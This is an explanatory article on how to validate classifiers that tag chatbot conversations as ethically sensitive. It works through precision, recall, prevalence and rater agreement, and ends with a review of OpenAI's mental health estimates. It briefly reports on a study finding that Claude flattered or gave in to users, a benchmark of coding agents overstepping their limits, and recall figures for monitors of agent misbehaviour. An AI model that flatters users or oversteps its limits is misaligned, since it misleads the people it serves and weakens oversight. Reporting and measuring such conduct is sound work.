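# Validating automated classifiers that tag conversations as ethically sensitive

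## What these classifiers do and how their errors are counted

Companies that run AI chatbots handle far more conversations than people could read, so they use automated classifiers to find the ones that touch on delicate matters, such as suicide risk, moral dilemmas, delusions, and advice about how to live. A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. These classifiers label all or part of a conversation with a tag (or flag), such as "possible self-harm". The tags determine which conversations researchers study and which ones influence the training of later models, and companies publish safety statistics based on tag counts. Validating a classifier means finding out how often its tags are right. This is hard for these categories because true cases are very rare, people who label the same conversation often disagree, and both the classifiers and the conversations change over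 time.

"Ethically sensitive" describes the situation in a conversation, not wrongdoing by the user or the model. A tag can be judged right or wrong only against a stated definition and purpose. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a small classifier on live chats in its Claude.ai app. It flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide or self-harm, and the flag brings up a banner with helplines. A novelist who sees the banner has done nothing wrong, and the flag is correct because Anthropic's definition includes fiction. If someone used the same flags to estimate how many users are at risk, the novelist would count as a false alarm.

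Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a project that used tags in all the main ways. One classifier picked out about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Another measured how often Claude flattered them or gave in to them, which was in 9% of those conversations. Anthropic then used the patterns it found to make up scenarios for training newer models. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues sorted dialogues into six types, including moral dilemmas and benign conversations. They used these tags only to make sure that their sample of 298 covered a wide range, so a few wrong tags do little harm.

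### Messages, conversations and users

A classifier can tag a single message, a whole conversation or a user, and this choice changes the measured rate. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rates can differ because a user counts after one such message and may send hundreds of ordinary ones.

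A classifier that tags individual messages needs a rule for combining those tags into one tag for the conversation. If one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand has about a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless conversation of 20 messages, assuming its mistakes are independent. A majority vote reduces these false flags but can miss conversations in which only a few messages are sensitive. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, combined message labels by majority vote, which suits its question of whether a person is mostly seeking information, getting a task done or expressing something. The same rule would work poorly for suicide risk, where the only sign may be one sentence in a long chat about homework.

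Some sensitive conversations cannot be identified from any single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary until they are read alongside earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a separate conversation. A classifier that evaluates each message separately will miss these requests, however accurate it is on individual messages.

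### Judges, trained classifiers and screeners

A language-model judge is a general language model that is given a written definition of the category along with the conversation, and outputs a label. A trained classifier is fitted to labelled examples without being given the definition, and outputs a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces an open model built to work as a judge, describes the trade-off between the two. Changing what a judge tags requires editing the definition, while changing a trained classifier requires new labels and retraining. However, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a judge working from the written policy, and it costs much less to run. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute for judge-style safety reasoning.

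People take shortcuts to reduce the cost of classification, and these shortcuts affect the labels. Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes a system that applies language-model judges to hundreds of millions of Bing Chat conversations a week. When the engineers put ten conversations into one prompt, 15–20% of the topic labels changed between repeated runs of that prompt. They also describe a cheaper method, training a small neural network on the judge's labels. The resulting classifier learns the category from those labels, including the judge's mistakes.

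Large pipelines often put a screener, a first classifier that takes little compute, in front of a judge that takes more. OpenAI does this for self-harm, using small, fast models designed to miss few cases and a reasoning model to review what they flag. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used the same arrangement on 1.5 million Claude conversations to find chats that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for severity. The screener kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The judge never reads what the screener drops, so their catch rates multiply. If the judge catches 90% of the true cases it reads, the pipeline catches only about 81% of all true cases.

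### The four outcomes

Take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 truly involve suicide risk. The true share, 0.1%, is the prevalence. A classifier goes through all of them, and every conversation lands in one of four cells:

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true flags) | 9,990 (false flags) | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 (missed cases) | 989,010 (correctly left alone) | 989,110 |
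| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, which many papers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of conversations outside the category that the classifier flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that belong to the category, here 900 of 10,890, or 8.3%. About 92% of this classifier's flags are therefore wrong, even though its false positive rate is 1%. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision and assume that a 1% rate means one flag in a hundred is wrong.

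Filling in the two columns of the table requires knowing the truth about each conversation. In practice, researchers use reference labels, which are human readers' judgements and contain errors, and sometimes even these are unavailable. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues) checked Anthropic's safety classifiers against "concern scores" from 1 to 5 assigned by a Claude model, and treated the scores as the truth. The classifiers and the scores agreed fairly well across groups of similar conversations (a correlation of 0.71), though two models can make the same mistake. The classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

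A trained classifier gives each conversation a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more false ones, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. A judge that gives only a label has no visible threshold, but the wording of the definition may have the same effect. If the judge rates severity, the threshold may be the level at which the researchers start counting a conversation as sensitive. A reported recall applies only to the threshold or definition used to measure it.

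### What rarity does to a count

The share of conversations that a classifier flags, errors included, is the apparent prevalence. It follows from the table that

apparent prevalence = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Two papers on language-model judges build on this identity: Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Solved for prevalence, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction, which recovers the true share once both error rates are known. In the example it gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1.09%, which is eleven times the truth. Here is what happens when the false positive rate falls and recall stays at 90%:

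| False positive rate | False flags | All flags | Precision | Apparent prevalence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% | 1.09% | 98.99% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,899 | 47% | 0.19% | 99.89% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.10% | 99.98% |
| Flags nothing at all | 0 | 0 | none to measure | 0% | 99.90% |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the count is nearly twice the true number. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through this case for the image-sharing site Pinterest and get an error of +90%. Their algebra also explains why false flags can distort the count more than missed cases. Missed cases can lower it by no more than the share missed, here 10%, but false flags can raise it by much more because they come from the other 999,000 conversations. *When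 Bayes goes bad* (2026) reached the same result by simulating nine levels of prevalence. When the true rate was very low, changes in recall made no visible difference to the gap between the observed and true rates.

For any useful classifier, the false positive rate sets a floor on the share of conversations flagged. With a rate of 1%, about 1% of conversations will be flagged even if the category is empty. Lee and colleagues give the prevalence at which missed cases and false flags balance. For a classifier that misses 10% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it is about 1%, so the classifier will overstate the prevalence of any rarer category.

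In the 0.01% row of the table, the number of flags matches the true number of cases, but one flag in ten is false and one true case in ten is missed. The count is right only because these errors happen to cancel. They would stop cancelling if prevalence doubled, so a total that once matched the truth is weak evidence that the classifier is good.

Classifier errors also distort trends. Collot and colleagues show that a classifier shrinks any real difference in prevalence by a factor of recall minus the false positive rate. With recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, that factor is 0.89, so most of the difference remains, but it is small relative to the number of false flags. If the true cases in the example doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the flagged total would rise by only 8%, from 10,890 to 11,780. An increase in the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1% would add 999 flags, more than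 the doubling did. OpenAI warned about its own estimates that, because the events are so rare, small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on the reported numbers.

*AICompanionBench* (2026), which tested language models as judges of chats between people and AI companions, found false positive rates on harmless chats ranging from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Companion chats are emotional even when harmless, so rates are probably much lower on ordinary traffic, which includes code and emails. They would need to be much lower for most flags to be correct if sensitive conversations are rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, calculates that at a prevalence of 1%, recall must be at least 99 times the false positive rate for at least half of the flags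 to be correct. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it must be at least 999 times the false positive rate, so a classifier with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of no more than 0.09%.

A low count can also mislead, because a flagged rate near zero limits how many flags can be false but not how many cases the classifier missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the failures that human reviewers found.

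### Why accuracy is no help

Accuracy is the share of all conversations, cases or not, that the classifier gets right. It is misleading when cases are rare, as the last row of the table shows. A program that never flags anything is right on 999,000 conversations in a million, so its accuracy is 99.9%, higher than that of the classifier with a 1% false positive rate or the one with 0.1%. Such a program scores higher the rarer the category is, because its accuracy is one minus the prevalence, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes.

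Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, propose balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of recall and the share of non-cases correctly left untagged. The do-nothing program scores only 50% on it. They want to compare AI models by how often each one misbehaves on a test set, and the true rates in their simulations ran from 1% to 50%. For a category at 0.1%, balanced accuracy barely distinguishes the classifiers with false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. They score 94.5% and 94.95%, although the first overstates the count elevenfold and the second less than twofold. This happens because balanced accuracy gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a point of false positive rate, even though in the example the first represents 10 conversations and the second 9,990.

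### Precision from an enriched sample

A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain, on average, one true case, which is too few to estimate recall. Researchers therefore build enriched samples that deliberately over-represent true cases. Suppose they collect 500 true cases and 500 other conversations. The classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 450 of the true cases and 5 of the others, so its precision is 98.9%. On the million conversations, the same classifier has a precision of 8.3%, because real traffic contains 999 harmless conversations for every true case and the enriched sample contains only one.

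*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) shows precision falling with prevalence in real data, though the data were financial. The detector flagged each sudden jump in the price of stock-index futures as an official economic announcement, and these flags were then checked against official calendars. On the dates of US central bank meetings, where every candidate was real, precision was 100%. On first Fridays of the month, with a prevalence of 82%, it was 91%. On a wider set of business days, with a prevalence of about 10%, it was 18.3%, far below the 95.5% that someone would expect from averaging the first two results. The formula behind the outcome table had predicted 17.7%. The detector was crude, with a false positive rate of 36%, so the size of the fall is specific to it, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier.

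Recall and the false positive rate carry over from one pool to another, as Huang and colleagues hold, but only roughly, and less well than the formula suggests. Their counts imply a recall of 90% on the central bank dates and about 66% on the wider set of days. For chatbots, the false positive rate depends on which harmless conversations are in the sample. Five hundred questions about the weather will produce fewer false flags than five hundred Dungeons & Dragons sessions. Small samples also leave the rate uncertain. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 500 harmless conversations, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% interval), and at that rate precision in the example would be 13%.

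One way around this is to draw a random sample of the conversations that the classifier flagged in live traffic. This measures its precision there directly, but not how many cases it missed. Another is to sample some groups more heavily and then reweight the results. Because one label was rare, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) sampled equal numbers of conversations from each of three labels that a judge had assigned, then weighted the results to match the labels' actual proportions. After weighting, its two human annotators agreed with the judge on an estimated 72% and 81% of all conversations.

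### Which error matters for which use

When the goal is to find cases, recall matters more than precision. Low precision gives reviewers more to read, but at 8.3% precision a reviewer still reads only about 12 flagged conversations for each true case, compared with 1,000 conversations picked at random. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The 100 missed cases are a more serious problem than the extra reading, especially if they are of one kind, like the translations that Anthropic's classifiers missed.

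The false positive rate matters most when a classifier is used for counting. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's judge to make that rate as low as possible while keeping recall above a minimum. They report that most of its false flags fall on borderline material close to the policy line. These items may be useful to a reviewer looking for problems, but they are still errors in a count. Apparent prevalence divided by true prevalence equals recall divided by precision, so recall and precision together show how far off a count is. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the label for conversations in which people express themselves had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35. In that validation sample, the classifier applied the label to about 2.2 times as many conversations as the human labeller did.

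Precision matters most for training data, because every tagged conversation goes into the set. With a precision of 8.3%, more than nine tenths of a training set on suicide risk would be about something else. Those false positives would be conversations that the classifier mistakes for suicide risk rather than a random sample, and a model trained on the set would learn from them. Studies of tagged conversations have the same problem. The futures data that Huang and colleagues used for their main analysis contained 473 false events and 308 real ones. The false events had their own pattern, which came largely from the detector's rule, and they made the measured effect look weaker under one common statistic and stronger under another. Researchers therefore cannot assume that false positives only weaken the result.

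## Ethical risk categories and the human labels behind them

The calculations so far assumed that each conversation's true label was known. But reported recall and precision also depend on how clear the categories are and how the researchers collected the reference labels.

### Six categories and how researchers checked them

To build their sample for *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng and colleagues started from ProsocialDialog, a public dataset that grades dialogues by four levels of risk, and found those levels too coarse. They then prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to put each of 1,000 dialogues into one of six categories:

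| Category | Definition given to GPT-4o | Examples given to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Serious illegal conduct | Breaks the law and poses an immediate risk | Theft, fraud, violence |
| Ethical violations | Breach ethical standards or company policy, but may be legal | Minor exaggerations, undisclosed conflicts of interest |
| Moral dilemmas | A choice between competing moral values | Loyalty versus honesty |
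| Social misconduct | Disrespectful or inappropriate, and could hurt or offend | Rude remarks, inappropriate jokes, dishonesty |
| Potentially harmful behaviours | Could damage well-being or relationships over time | Excessive screen time, procrastination |
| Benign conversations | No ethical, legal or moral concern | Chat about hobbies |

Two authors independently judged whether the category GPT-4o chose plausibly described the main ethical problem in each of 298 dialogues, about 50 per category. They disagreed on fewer than 5%, mostly dialogues with several problems, and settled these by discussion.

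This is a weak test, because a label can be plausible without being the one a reader would have chosen. The 5% also appears to measure how often the two authors disagreed, and the paper does not give the share of labels they rejected. In an earlier study, *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) read 20 conversations from each category that GPT-4 had assigned and found that the labels were right 89.2% of the time on average. That figure leaves a similar gap, because it measures precision but not recall.

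The check is adequate for drawing a varied sample, but Deng and colleagues also report how well chatbots did in each category, and comparing those results depends on the labels being right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, averaged 5.8 out of 10 on serious illegal conduct and 7.4 on moral dilemmas.

*ETHICMIND* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes more demanding use of the same six categories, tagging the conversation after every user message and using the tag to influence the chatbot's reply. Serious illegal conduct may lead to a direct warning, and a moral dilemma to a list of pros and cons. The paper describes the tag as an "operational risk signal" rather than an authoritative moral judgement. It reports a human check with the same design and numbers as the one above. That check covered labels from the original prompt, but the running system uses a reworded prompt that drops dishonesty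 from the examples of social misconduct and adds excessive drinking to the harmful behaviours, so the system's own tags still need a check.

### One conversation under six definitions

*ETHICMIND* includes a short conversation that shows how the categories overlap. A user asks whether they can report their ex-stepdaughter to the police. The user then explains that they are just tired of dealing with her, and in the last message says they will report her anyway.

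On its own, the opening question could be a benign request for legal information, or a moral dilemma if the stepdaughter has done something wrong and the user is torn between loyalty and duty. Both readings seem less likely after the second message, in which the user gives tiredness as the reason and mentions no offence. Calling the police on someone for being tiresome is disrespectful, so social misconduct fits. It could also damage a relationship over time, which is part of the definition of potentially harmful behaviour. After the last message, serious illegal conduct is also possible, because knowingly making a false report is a crime in many countries, but the user never says the report would be false. If the report were true but spiteful, someone could argue for an ethical violation.

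The prompt contains no rule for choosing between categories that both fit, or for deciding whether to label what users have done, what they plan to do or what they only ask about. Two careful readers could therefore choose different categories, and each would probably accept the other's choice as plausible. This would count as a success in a plausibility check, but as a disagreement if independently chosen labels were compared. The categories also overlap in Deng and colleagues' discussion of their results, which gives dishonesty and minor theft as examples of ethical violations, although their prompt lists dishonesty under social misconduct and theft under serious illegal conduct.

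A rule of precedence would help, such as "choose the most serious category that clearly applies". Another solution is to allow more than one tag.

### Two validations with independently chosen labels

In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic let each emotional conversation with Claude carry several tags, such as coaching, companionship and romantic roleplay. The appendix explains that raters in a pilot had trouble agreeing on a single topic. For example, a conversation about a difficult situation at work could include advice about a colleague, career coaching and signs of burnout. Anthropic also merged psychotherapy and counselling into one category because the labels overlapped so much. Even so, most conversations in every category except sexual roleplay also received the interpersonal advice tag.

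To validate the tags, three raters independently labelled 11 conversations, discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. They then independently labelled a total of 100 conversations. Claude's tags matched the human labels 84.3% of the time for the type of conversation, 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% for whether the user mainly wanted a piece of content written.

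This is a better test than asking whether a label is plausible, because the raters chose their own labels. Anthropic had also revised its definitions on a separate public dataset until agreement passed 80%, so it did not tune them to the final sample. But the 100 conversations came from users who had submitted feedback or reported bugs, and these may differ from ordinary conversations. The appendix gives no recall or precision for individual categories, so Claude could have done badly on a rare category without much effect on overall agreement. It also omits the agreement among the three raters on the 100 conversations. If they agreed with each other only 85% of the time, 84.3% would be about as good as a classifier could do. Samples of this size are common in the field, and Sharma and colleagues validated their ratings of Claude conversations on only 50.

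Anthropic looked for conversations that its categories missed. It had Claude separately judge whether each of about 116,000 random conversations was emotionally significant, and 86% of those it judged significant had at least one emotional tag. Many of the untagged ones involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic had deliberately excluded. This is useful evidence about coverage, but Claude supplied both sets of labels and could have missed the same conversations both times.

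For *How People Use ChatGPT*, one of the two authors labelled about 50 conversations from each of four countries as asking, doing or expressing, without seeing the classifier's output. After a few ambiguous conversations were removed, 194 remained. The classifier's label matched the author's in 81% of them, but its precision for expressing was only 0.35.

The low precision comes largely from the single-label rule. Few people in this study only expressed a feeling. Someone might describe their symptoms at length and then ask what a new medicine does. The author would label such a conversation as asking, while the classifier often chose expressing. The paper treats the measured share of expressive conversations as a "noisy upper bound". The recall of 0.78 is also uncertain, because the published figures imply that the author labelled no more than about two dozen conversations as expressing.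 The 95% interval for recall therefore runs from about 58% to 90%, or wider.

### Cohen's kappa and rare categories

Two raters can agree on most conversations simply because both hardly ever flag anything. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. If P<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each rater kept the same flagging rate but flagged at random, then

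kappa = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters read 10,000 conversations:

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Rater A does not flag | 30 | 9,920 | 9,950 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The two raters agree on 9,940 of 10,000 conversations, or 99.4%. Each flags 0.5% of them, so they would agree on 0.005² + 0.995², or 99.005%, by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.994 − 0.99005) / (1 − 0.99005), or about 0.40. If each rater had flagged half of the conversations and they had still disagreed on 60, agreement would also be 99.4%, but kappa would be 0.99.

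Of the 50 conversations that one rater flags, the other also flags 20, or 40%. When two raters flag the same small share of conversations, kappa is almost equal to this overlap, which is why it is 0.40 here.

Researchers often explain away a low kappa in a rare category as a "prevalence paradox". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether AI coding agents overstep their limits, reports that one judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer violations. It attributes the negative values mainly to rarity. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was exactly zero in some subsets because one annotator gave every item the same label. The paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement differently and stayed high.

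AC1 is a poor replacement when the rare cases matter most. In the example above it is 0.994, the same as raw agreement. Suppose instead that the two raters each flag 50 conversations and have none in common. Raw agreement is then 99% and AC1 is 0.99, but kappa is slightly below zero, which fairly reflects the raters' failure to agree on any flagged case. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets its own low kappa this way. Three language models rarely applied one of its labels and agreed on most items, but they did not agree on which items deserved the label.

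Kappa becomes unstable when a sample contains only two or three flagged items, since changing a single label can move it a long way. The solution is to label more conversations that are likely to be ethically sensitive and to publish all four counts from the two-by-two agreement table, so readers can calculate the overlap themselves.

Deng and colleagues used a different set of labels, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, marking where chatbots had failed in 2,980 simulated dialogues. Three people reviewed 100 of these, and by majority vote they judged 92% of the labels appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed 77–89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20–0.35. Deng and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the uneven split between appropriate and inappropriate labels. That is part of the explanation, but values this low also suggest that reviewers often disagreed about which labels were faulty.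 The 92% is therefore stronger evidence that most labels were acceptable than that the reviewers could identify the bad ones.

### Errors in the reference labels

Even a perfect classifier will score badly if the reference labels are wrong. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 50 true cases, and the raters find all 50 but also flag 50 others by mistake. A perfect classifier flags only the 50 true cases, so its measured recall against the 100 reference cases is 50%. The raters mislabeled only 0.5% of the conversations, but half of their flags are wrong because true cases are so rare. Missed cases lower measured precision in the same way. If the raters had found only 25 of the 50 true cases and made no false flags, the perfect classifier's measured precision would be 50%.

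A classifier that makes the same mistakes as the raters looks better than it is, whereas independent errors usually make it look worse. If raters flag 100 conversations, half of them wrongly, and the classifier flags the same 100, its measured recall and precision are both 100%, although half of its flags are wrong. This is a concern when the same raters label both the training and test data, or when raters have seen a model's answer. In *AICompanionBench*, one annotator labelled all 2,123 conversations, then reviewed the labels alongside model predictions before finalising them. Some of the changes probably corrected real mistakes, but others may have moved the labels towards errors that the models shared. The benchmark then used the final labels to score models.

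Models can help find labelling mistakes if people make the final decision. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of when AI systems should warn or refuse users who send text and images, two annotators labelled 27,819 items and agreed on 85.5%. The researchers sent the 4,032 disagreements for another review, along with 932 items on which the annotators agreed but a model's assessment differed. Including those 932 was sensible because two annotators can make the same mistake. But items on which the annotators and the model all agreed were not reviewed again, so any mistake all three shared would have been missed. Reviewing a random sample of these items would show how often that happens.

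### What a score means when cases are rare

A trained classifier's score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the conversation is a true case, as people tend to read it, only if the classifier is calibrated. This means that about 90% of conversations with that score are true cases. Calibration depends on prevalence.

Suppose researchers calibrate a classifier on a set in which half of the conversations are true cases. Among those that score 0.9, there are nine true cases for every non-case. In live traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 non-cases for every true case, instead of one. The ratio of true cases to non-cases at that score therefore falls from 9 to 1 to 9 to 999, so a conversation that scores 0.9 has a 9 in 1,008 chance of being a true case, or about 0.9%. A conversation would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being one.

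Statisticians call this change in the mix prior shift. The general correction converts the score to odds, multiplies by the odds of a case in live traffic, and divides by the odds of a case in the calibration data. It assumes that the cases and the non-cases each look the same in both places. If the researchers had filled the non-case half with difficult examples, such as fiction about suicide, the correction would lower the scores too much, because the ordinary emails and code in live traffic would rarely score 0.9. It is safer to label a random sample of live conversations at each score level and count the true cases. Confidence levels that a judge states in writing, such as "90% confident," need the same check.

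Labelling errors also affect calibration. A classifier calibrated on human labels estimates the chance that the raters would flag a conversation. If half of their flags are mistakes, as in the example above, this estimate can be very different from the chance that the conversation is a true case.

### Majority vote, expert review and keeping the disagreement

Researchers often have several people label each conversation and take the majority's answer. This greatly reduces careless mistakes. If three raters each wrongly flag 1% of non-cases, and their mistakes are independent, the majority wrongly flags only 0.03%. When only 0.1% of conversations are true cases, this reduction can determine whether most of the reference cases are real. Voting helps less with missed cases. Under the same assumption, three raters who each find 60% of the true cases will find about 65% by majority.

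These gains disappear when raters disagree for a reason other than carelessness. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, unclear definitions and differences in values. The researchers took 350 conversations from DICES, a dataset of chatbot replies rated for safety by many people, and fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels. The rules showed that some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe because the user was hostile, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the instructions did not specify whether that was acceptable.

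Raters who judge the wrong part of a conversation need better training, and an unclear definition needs rewriting, but neither remedy will resolve a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority considered safe, and a majority vote discards those judgements. The rules describe what people objected to but not why, and a language model supplied many of the concepts in them. They are therefore better for finding problems in the instructions than for explaining what a group believes.

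Experts also disagree about subjects like suicide risk. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability on the eight rating scales ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where values under 0.40 count as poor. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

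One scale measured how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. Another thought that suggesting professional help was enough. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2, and the average of 3 matches neither judgment. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging hides real differences between clinical approaches.

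The study had only three experts, and they rated chatbot responses, which may be harder than deciding whether a user mentioned suicide. The reliability figures are also low partly because many responses got similar ratings, much as kappa is low when cases are rare. Still, the interviews support the view that the psychiatrists were applying different standards and not just making mistakes. OpenAI's clinicians, who also judged chatbot responses, agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Having one expert settle every dispute will make the labels more consistent, but the labels will then depend on which expert the researchers chose.

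The alternative is to keep the disagreement in the data. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forcing raters to pick one answer with letting them mark every answer they consider reasonable. For the conversation about the stepdaughter, a rater could mark both social misconduct and potentially harmful behaviour. A judge that chose either would be right, and one that chose "benign" would still be wrong. This separates real mistakes from reasonable differences, which a single forced label cannot do. Marking every reasonable answer takes more effort, though, and raters can accept so many answers that almost any tag passes.

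For a conversation that is clearly about suicide, a majority vote with expert review of the disputed labels is probably enough. For moral dilemmas and other categories with uncertain edges, the individual labels are worth keeping because different uses need different rules for combining them. A team looking for missed cases can read everything that any rater flagged, while a team building training data may want only the conversations that all raters flagged. Researchers publishing a count can report both figures. In the example of 10,000 conversations, both raters flagged 0.2% and at least one flagged 0.8%, so the estimate varies fourfold depending on how disagreement is treated.

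## OpenAI's estimates of mental health conversations in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It also reported that an updated GPT-5 model responded to these users much better than earlier models had. The estimates depend on classifiers that find the relevant conversations, and the reported improvement also depends on graders that judge whether the chatbot's responses were acceptable.

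### The categories and the rates

OpenAI defined its categories in detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the model responses it does and does not want. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as isolated delusions. The emotional reliance taxonomy distinguishes healthy use from patterns such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships or obligations. Outside experts reviewed the definitions.

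| Category | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% (potentially heightened attachment) | 0.03% (potentially heightened attachment) |

The two suicide rates use different definitions. A user who hints at suicidal thoughts adds to the message rate but not to the user rate, so the share of users with any sign of suicidal thinking is probably above 0.15%. The categories also overlap, so adding the three user rates would count some people twice.

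Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the same rate to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people "expressing suicidal plans or intent". OpenAI had written of "potential" planning or intent, and omitting that word matters because some of those 1.35 million are false flags, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many.

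OpenAI says it tolerates some false positives to improve recall, but in this publication it does not report precision, recall or a margin of error for any of the six rates, or say whether it corrected them for false flags. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the rates are too high or too low. An uncorrected count would be three times the true count if recall were 75% and precision 25%, but half the true count if recall were 40% and precision 80%. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that later measurements may not be comparable.

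Later documents do not fill this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) mentions "wide error bars" on measurements from live traffic but does not quantify them, and the measurements concern the model's bad responses rather than users in distress. Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, nor the update that followed in May contains new rates.

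OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports recall for a different classifier, which monitors AI coding agents for misbehaviour. It caught 97.6% of serious cases in repeated runs on 21 transcripts, but only 69% on 63 borderline ones. A similar breakdown would be useful for mental health, where many conversations are borderline.

### From messages to users

Even a classifier that is accurate on messages can miscount users. Suppose it wrongly flags one in 100,000 messages, and a single flagged message is enough to count the user. Someone who shows no signs of crisis and sends 100 messages a week then has about a 0.1% chance of being counted. If everyone sent that many messages, the share of users counted by mistake would exceed the share OpenAI reported for psychosis or mania.

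Most people send fewer messages than that. Gizmodo cites about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 22 per user. At that average, the hypothetical classifier would wrongly flag about 0.02% of users. This is almost a third of the published 0.07%, although the same errors would make up only a tenth of the published message rate. Errors inflate the user count more because real signs are concentrated among a few people, while random errors are spread over many. OpenAI's figures imply about three flagged messages for each user flagged for psychosis or mania.

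Real errors are not entirely random, however. A novelist writing about a character with psychosis might trigger dozens of false flags in a week but add only one user to the count, so the user rate is less inflated than the calculation suggests. Three flagged messages per user is also weak evidence that the flags are right, since the novelist would also produce several flags from one user.

Counting users this way also improves recall. A classifier that catches half of the relevant messages has an 87.5% chance of catching a user who sends three of them, if its misses are independent. So precision and recall for messages, even if OpenAI published them, would not show how accurate the user rates are. Researchers would have to sample flagged and unflagged users and read a week of each person's conversations to measure that. They would also need to know OpenAI's rule for moving from messages or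 conversations to users, which the publication does not explain.

### Three kinds of evidence for better responses

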